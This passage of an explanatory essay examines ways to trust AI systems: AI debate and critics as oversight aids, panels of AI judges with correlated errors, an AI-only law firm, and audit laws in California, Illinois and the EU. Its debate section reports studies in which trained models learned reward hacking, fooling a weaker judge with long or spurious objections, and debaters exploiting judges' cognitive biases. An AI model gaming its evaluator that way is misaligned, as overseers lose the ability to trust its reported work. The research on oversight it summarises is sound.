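| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the AI judges' accuracy, because it helped the side with the right answer more, whereas making the single adviser more persuasive lowered their accuracy.

These results are encouraging, but the judges lacked only information. Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, a debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right. The ministry's officials could read every document the system used and still not follow its reasoning.

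Later experiments come closer to that situation, with mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't improve it. Carro and colleagues see this as support for using debate to help people oversee AI. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an official who relied on such a debate could still be wrong in about four cases out of ten. Across two of their experiments, even people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

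AI judges varied even more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which almost certainly wasn't chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. They had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and another criticise its answers, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit,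 and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest checking whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on a debate. That check requires questions with known answers, so the ministry would have to assume that a critic that can find mistakes in a computer program can also find them in a forecast for 2070.

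Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges explained their verdicts in 196 debates where one side used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. They sided with that debater 62% of the time. No kind of evidence they cited as their main reason protected them from the effect.

This matters more if a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train a model, because the model can learn to fool the judge instead of learning the task (reward hacking). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts, withholding the known right answers. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained reliable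 for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%.

The improvement depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues describe another recent experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

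### AI systems as the peers

The ministry could also ask several AI systems to review the forecast, as a journal asks several referees. Suppose three AI judges each give the right verdict on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least two of them are:

- exactly two right: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384
- all three right: 0.8³ = 0.512

The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the judges share all their errors, the second and third add nothing and the majority is right only 80% of the time. The table adds a case in between, where the judges behave like copies of one another on a random half of the questions and independently on the rest:

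| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half the questions | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| All shared | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The ministry can see only how often the judges agree. Judges who share more errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Frequent agreement could therefore mislead the ministry unless it knows how often the judges make the same errors.

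Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. That comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are, because a tempting wrong answer could attract even unrelated models. But a panel that agrees on a wrong answer is still wrong, whatever the reason. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

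Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. For the same reason, measuring agreement with Utah's doctors would penalise a prescription system that was better than the doctors.

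AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judges marked written answers from 39 models. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

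Newer studies express the problem as a number of effective judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much independent evidence as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would provide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, or 51 of them, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that using different model families, instructions or training runs didn't eliminate the shared errors.

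Adding more judges of the same sort soon stops helping. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and instructions. With an average correlation of 0.36, they were worth about 2.6 independent judges, and even a million would be worth less than 2.8. The panel still did better than any one of its judges, so a vote can be worth taking. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, it barely was. The best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. (Its closeness to the 89.6% calculated above is a coincidence.)

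A panel of different models can judge more accurately if its members discuss the question. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Discussion didn't help panels of seven copies of one model. In those panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong.

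### Whether human professions have the same weakness

Human reviewers share errors too. The anaesthetists, for example, rated the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Goel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga that found recruiters prefer candidates with skills like their own. Members of a profession also learn from many of the same teachers and textbooks, just as AI models learn from much of the same text.

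Voting doesn't always make human judges much more accurate either. In two of Carro and colleagues' experiments, individual judges were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote in small groups raised this to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. The samples were small, and the participants were members of the public, not professionals.

The weakness is probably worse for AI, though direct comparisons are scarce. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. A few companies also supply most of the leading models, so thousands of organisations may use the same reviewer. A profession also has the advantage that it can discover a shared mistake when its patients keep getting worse. It would lose this advantage in the pension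 case, where nobody will see the result for decades.

A weaker reviewer can therefore be more useful than a second strong one, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer is right 80% of the time. Agreement from an exact copy adds nothing, like the disciple's agreement in Goldman's example. But if a human economist who is right only 70% of the time agrees, and her errors are independent of the AI's, the chance that they are right rises to

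(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%

She would have to reach her verdict before seeing the AI's, unlike the reviewing doctors in Utah. The ministry should treat her disagreement as a reason to look at the forecast again rather than just count votes, since two copies of the AI would outvote her every time.

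## An AI law firm and accredited auditors: trusting those who answer for the system

If the pension forecast is wrong, neither the AI system that produced it nor those that reviewed it can compensate anyone. But someone who loses money through a solicitor's mistake can complain to a regulator and claim on the solicitor's insurance. An AI system might deserve trust for a similar reason if qualified people have to answer for what it does. Purves and colleagues' account of trust, which covers the institution around a system, allows for this.

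In England, solicitors now take responsibility for the work of an AI law firm. Legislators in California, Illinois and the European Union have instead turned to assessors, who examine AI systems or the companies that build them. This approach requires someone to decide who is fit to be an assessor.

### What Garfield does

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law. The SRA calls it the first purely AI-based firm it has allowed to provide regulated legal services. Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them through the courts cost too much.

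Garfield helps people recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a case proceeds:

1. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is still within the legal time limit and whether the debtor seems able to pay.
2. The client chooses between a polite reminder, which costs £2, and a formal letter before legal action, which costs £7.50. The letter tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI system.
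3. If the debtor replies, the system asks the client about the debtor's reasons for not paying and drafts a response.
4. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system can start a court claim, ask for judgment if the debtor ignores it, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial.

The client has to approve every step. This is a good check on the facts, since a plumber knows whether he fitted the boiler, but a poor one on the law, because he probably doesn't know how much interest he can claim or what a court expects a letter to contain.

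Young is better placed to check the law. When the firm launched, he was reading the documents the system generated in live claims. Once he was confident in them, he planned to read only a sample, chosen by risk. Utah's prescription pilots reduce human checking similarly, but Utah fixed the number of patients in each phase in advance. The SRA promised closer oversight at first, but its announcement didn't specify when that should end.

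### What the regulator judged

Young spent eight months on the process, which he called "very exhaustive". He said the SRA looked at the product, the people and the risks. It wanted reassurance that the firm had ways to check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also checked how the firm was managing hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Garfield's system can't propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for such models.

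That restriction is a judgement about what the AI can do well, but otherwise the SRA seems mainly to have judged the firm. Its announcement says that named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and that the firm must have a minimum level of insurance to protect clients. It mentions no exam, error rate or comparison with human solicitors.

A conventional law firm works similarly. The regulator doesn't read a trainee's letters, but it can hold a qualified solicitor responsible for them. The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* observes that Garfield's structure begins with human oversight instead of human input. So the profession has judged Garfield's solicitors, who judge the system. This is reasonable for a £500 debt, because an experienced litigator can easily tell a good letter from a bad one. It would be less reasonable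 if the system gave advice that its solicitors couldn't understand.

### The record since

On 14 May 2026, Garfield won its first trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, had paid about £400 to use it to pursue a hospitality business for unpaid fees. The business hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded Taquidir £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*.

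The system prepared the case, including the witness statements, but a human barrister presented it. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that he said the AI-drafted documents were "more than sufficient" for the trial. This is a favourable judgement from a qualified person who had to use the documents, although Garfield had hired him. The win itself is weaker evidence, because the client may simply have been owed the money.

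By its own count, the firm has processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim. To judge its competence from this, we would also need to know how much those clients were owed and how much they would have recovered without Garfield, since some debtors pay as soon as they get any formal letter. A serious mistake that happens once in every 1,000 claims could easily be absent from a record of this size.

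Other firms have followed. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lawfairy completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who used it to get a UK visa. According to *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026), Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation, launched in November 2026 and describes itself as AI-powered but "human first".

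### Why liability isn't enough

Lawyers who answer for their work still make mistakes with AI, even at firms with a great deal to lose. Legal Cheek mentions that a London court criticised the law firm Pinsent Masons in May 2026 over false submissions based on AI, and that the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to acknowledge hallucinations in a court filing that April.

Liability gives a firm a reason to look for mistakes, but only if looking costs less than it saves. Suppose that 1 in 100 of an AI law firm's letters contains a mistake that costs the client £300, and that the firm must repay any client who notices. A solicitor whose time is worth £150 an hour can read a letter in two minutes, which costs the firm £5, and she catches 80% of the mistakes. Even if every client notices, reading a letter saves the firm an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £300 = £2.40, which is less than the £5 it costs.

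Now suppose the system can pick out a risky tenth of the letters, which contain half of all the mistakes. The mistake rate among them is 5%, so reading them is more worthwhile:

| Letters read | Mistakes the solicitor catches | Clients who notice a mistake | Average saving per letter | Worth £5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any letter | 80% | All | £2.40 | No |
| Riskiest tenth | 80% | All | £12.00 | Yes |
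| Riskiest tenth | 80% | One in four | £3.00 | No |
| Riskiest tenth | 5% | All | £0.75 | No |

The second row supports Young's plan to sample by risk. A solicitor would also find it hard to read everything at Garfield's prices, since £5 of her time costs more than the firm charges for a reminder.

In the third row, liability fails because clients don't notice the harm. This matters for Garfield, because a client who recovers £900 may never learn that a better letter would have recovered £1,000. In the last row, the solicitor can't recognise most of the mistakes. She will take the blame when one comes to light, and the threat of losing her right to practise might make her read more letters, but reading them would hardly help her prevent mistakes.

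Liability also protects some people better than others. The SRA requires the firm to have insurance to protect its clients, but someone who receives a mistaken demand for money isn't a client. He can defend himself in court, but he may pay because he is frightened or doesn't know the law.

Defenders of liability can reply that a firm can reduce mistakes without catching every one. Having to pay for mistakes gives it a reason to test the system before launch and to turn down work that its solicitors couldn't check. Young thinks people will still want human lawyers in larger and more complicated cases. A liable firm also gives an injured client someone to claim against, which is valuable even if the firm couldn't have prevented the injury.

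### What insurers could add

An insurer can see patterns in mistakes that a single firm can't. If 1 in 1,000 claims involved a serious mistake, an insurer covering 100 firms like Garfield, each with 600 claims, would expect about 60 such mistakes. That is enough to notice if one type of system or claim produced far more than its share. The insurer could then raise the premium, refuse to cover certain work, or insist on better checks. It would have a financial reason to get this right, and it wouldn't need to understand how the AI works.

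But insurers learn only about the mistakes that lead to claims, so they would miss the client who should have recovered another £100. They also have little evidence to judge a system that is new or has just had a major update. And insurance weakens the motive to avoid mistakes that liability is supposed to create, because the insurer pays for most of the harm. Insurers can restore some of that motive by making the firm pay the first part of each claim.

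### California's two laws

Accredited assessors could supply some of the knowledge that liability doesn't. On 9 September 2026 the governor of California approved two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405.

SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors should apply for the status and what would make them lose it. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

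The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, and a favourable assessment doesn't count as the state's endorsement. If someone later sues over harm from the system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

Earlier drafts promised developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Another draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a certified system's developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators were probably right to drop these provisions. Nobody had established that the assessments behind certification were accurate, yet certification would have made it harder for injured people to get compensation.

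AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law will have to register with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors must describe their services, list any accreditations and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They must have the skills each audit needs, and the agency can remove them for breaking the rules. But the law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's skills before registering it.

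The law also requires auditors to display their registration number in their advertising. The agency's website must explain that registration isn't an endorsement, but customers who see only the advertisement could easily assume that the state has checked the auditor's work. They could then trust an auditor who doesn't deserve it.

Licensed accountants, by contrast, automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. So a peer body does judge some AI auditors, but its members are experts in accounting.

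### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest AI models. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in the safety of such models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in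 the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

No public body approves the auditors, so the developer decides who is competent enough. It must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

The developer also writes the framework. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities would become dangerous, but lets the company choose those thresholds. Suppose a company promises to delay any model that gives useful help with more than half of the steps in making a weapon. An auditor could truthfully report that the company kept this promise, even if a model that helps with only a third of the steps is already dangerous.

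Still, an audit is useful, because without one the public has only the company's word that it follows its own rules. If the company breaks those rules, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. People harmed by a model can't sue under this Act, though they keep whatever rights they have under other laws.

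### The European assessment

The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to pass a "conformity assessment" before a company can sell it. The assessment covers requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If the system passes, the company adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles, and can sell the system throughout the EU. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

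For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the company does the assessment itself. Independent assessors called notified bodies examine some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. National authorities decide which organisations can be notified bodies.

These duties haven't yet begun. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

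| Law | Who assesses | Who approves the assessor | What they examine | What a pass brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | A designated organisation, if the developer wants one | A state agency | The risks of an AI system | Possible evidence in court |
| AB 1405 (California) | A registered auditor | Nobody tests it before it registers | Controls needed to comply with state law | A signed report |
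| SB 315 (Illinois) | An outside auditor | Nobody, so the developer chooses | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | A published report |
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | The company itself | Nobody | The Act's requirements | The CE mark |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and many products | A notified body | A national authority | The Act's requirements | The CE mark |

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to the EU treating a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They argue that acceptable risk and trustworthiness are different, and doubt that such regulation can reliably produce trust that matches how trustworthy AI systems are.

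Suppose, for example, that a recruitment program wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. A regulator might accept that risk because human recruiters wrongly reject 25% and the program costs much less. But an applicant wants to know whether the program will judge her fairly, and it may make most of its mistakes with people like her. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it and who benefits, and here applicants bear it while the employer saves money.

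The EU's approach is partly defensible, because Simion and Kelp's account also needs a threshold for how many mistakes are too many, and a public law is a better place to set it than a sales brochure. But if the company first decides for itself that the remaining risks are acceptable, applicants can learn little more from the CE mark than from the brochure.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

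Even an outside auditor has a reason to be lenient with the company that pays it if it wants to be hired again. California and Illinois both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but neither stops a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year.

AB 1405 also forbids auditors from checking their own work and from seeking a job with the company they are auditing. An earlier draft would have stopped them from joining that company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that rule, so an auditor can apply for a job there once the audit is over.

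Governments could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditors and paying them from a common fund. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the funding.

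Illinois could do something similar without creating a new tax, because its Act already makes large developers share the cost of running the law. The state could add the auditors' fees to those charges and assign the auditors itself. DLA Piper mentions a federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

### Whether the auditor has a valid test

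AI auditors often have nothing to measure as directly as the Gujarat auditors could measure smoke. Supporters of AB 1405 compared AI audits with audits of company accounts, but accountants have detailed rules about what counts as income. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier version of the bill was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors' quality, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the objection doesn't depend on the Chamber's motives. The final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones are available.

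An auditor's honesty can't make up for a poor test. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, and an honest auditor passes all 800 sound ones. If its test finds 60% of the faulty systems, the auditor also passes the other 80, so about 9% of the systems it passes are faulty. If the test finds only 10%, the auditor passes 180 faulty systems, and about 18% of the systems it passes are faulty, which is hardly better than the 20% expected with no audit.

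One reply is that standards usually develop after auditing begins. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards later audit requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write the standards. The enacted law leaves more of that work to working groups and auditors, which makes it easier to adopt better tests but also easier for an auditor to choose a lenient one.

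Before designating auditors, the agency could check how good their tests are by having engineers hide known faults in several AI systems and counting how many each applicant finds. This would give it some evidence of an auditor's accuracy, which a list of past jobs on a CV does not. The same trial would suit Utah's outside evaluators and any medical board that licensed clinical AI. But it would cover only the kinds of fault that engineers know how to plant, and a system stronger than its assessors may have others.

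Insurers could also pay for the assessments. They lose money if they insure a dangerous system that an auditor passed, so they have a reason to prefer strict auditors. American insurers already do this for cars by funding IIHS, which examined Waymo's crash record. But car insurers have millions of past crashes to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record of the catastrophes that Illinois wants to prevent. A single catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay.
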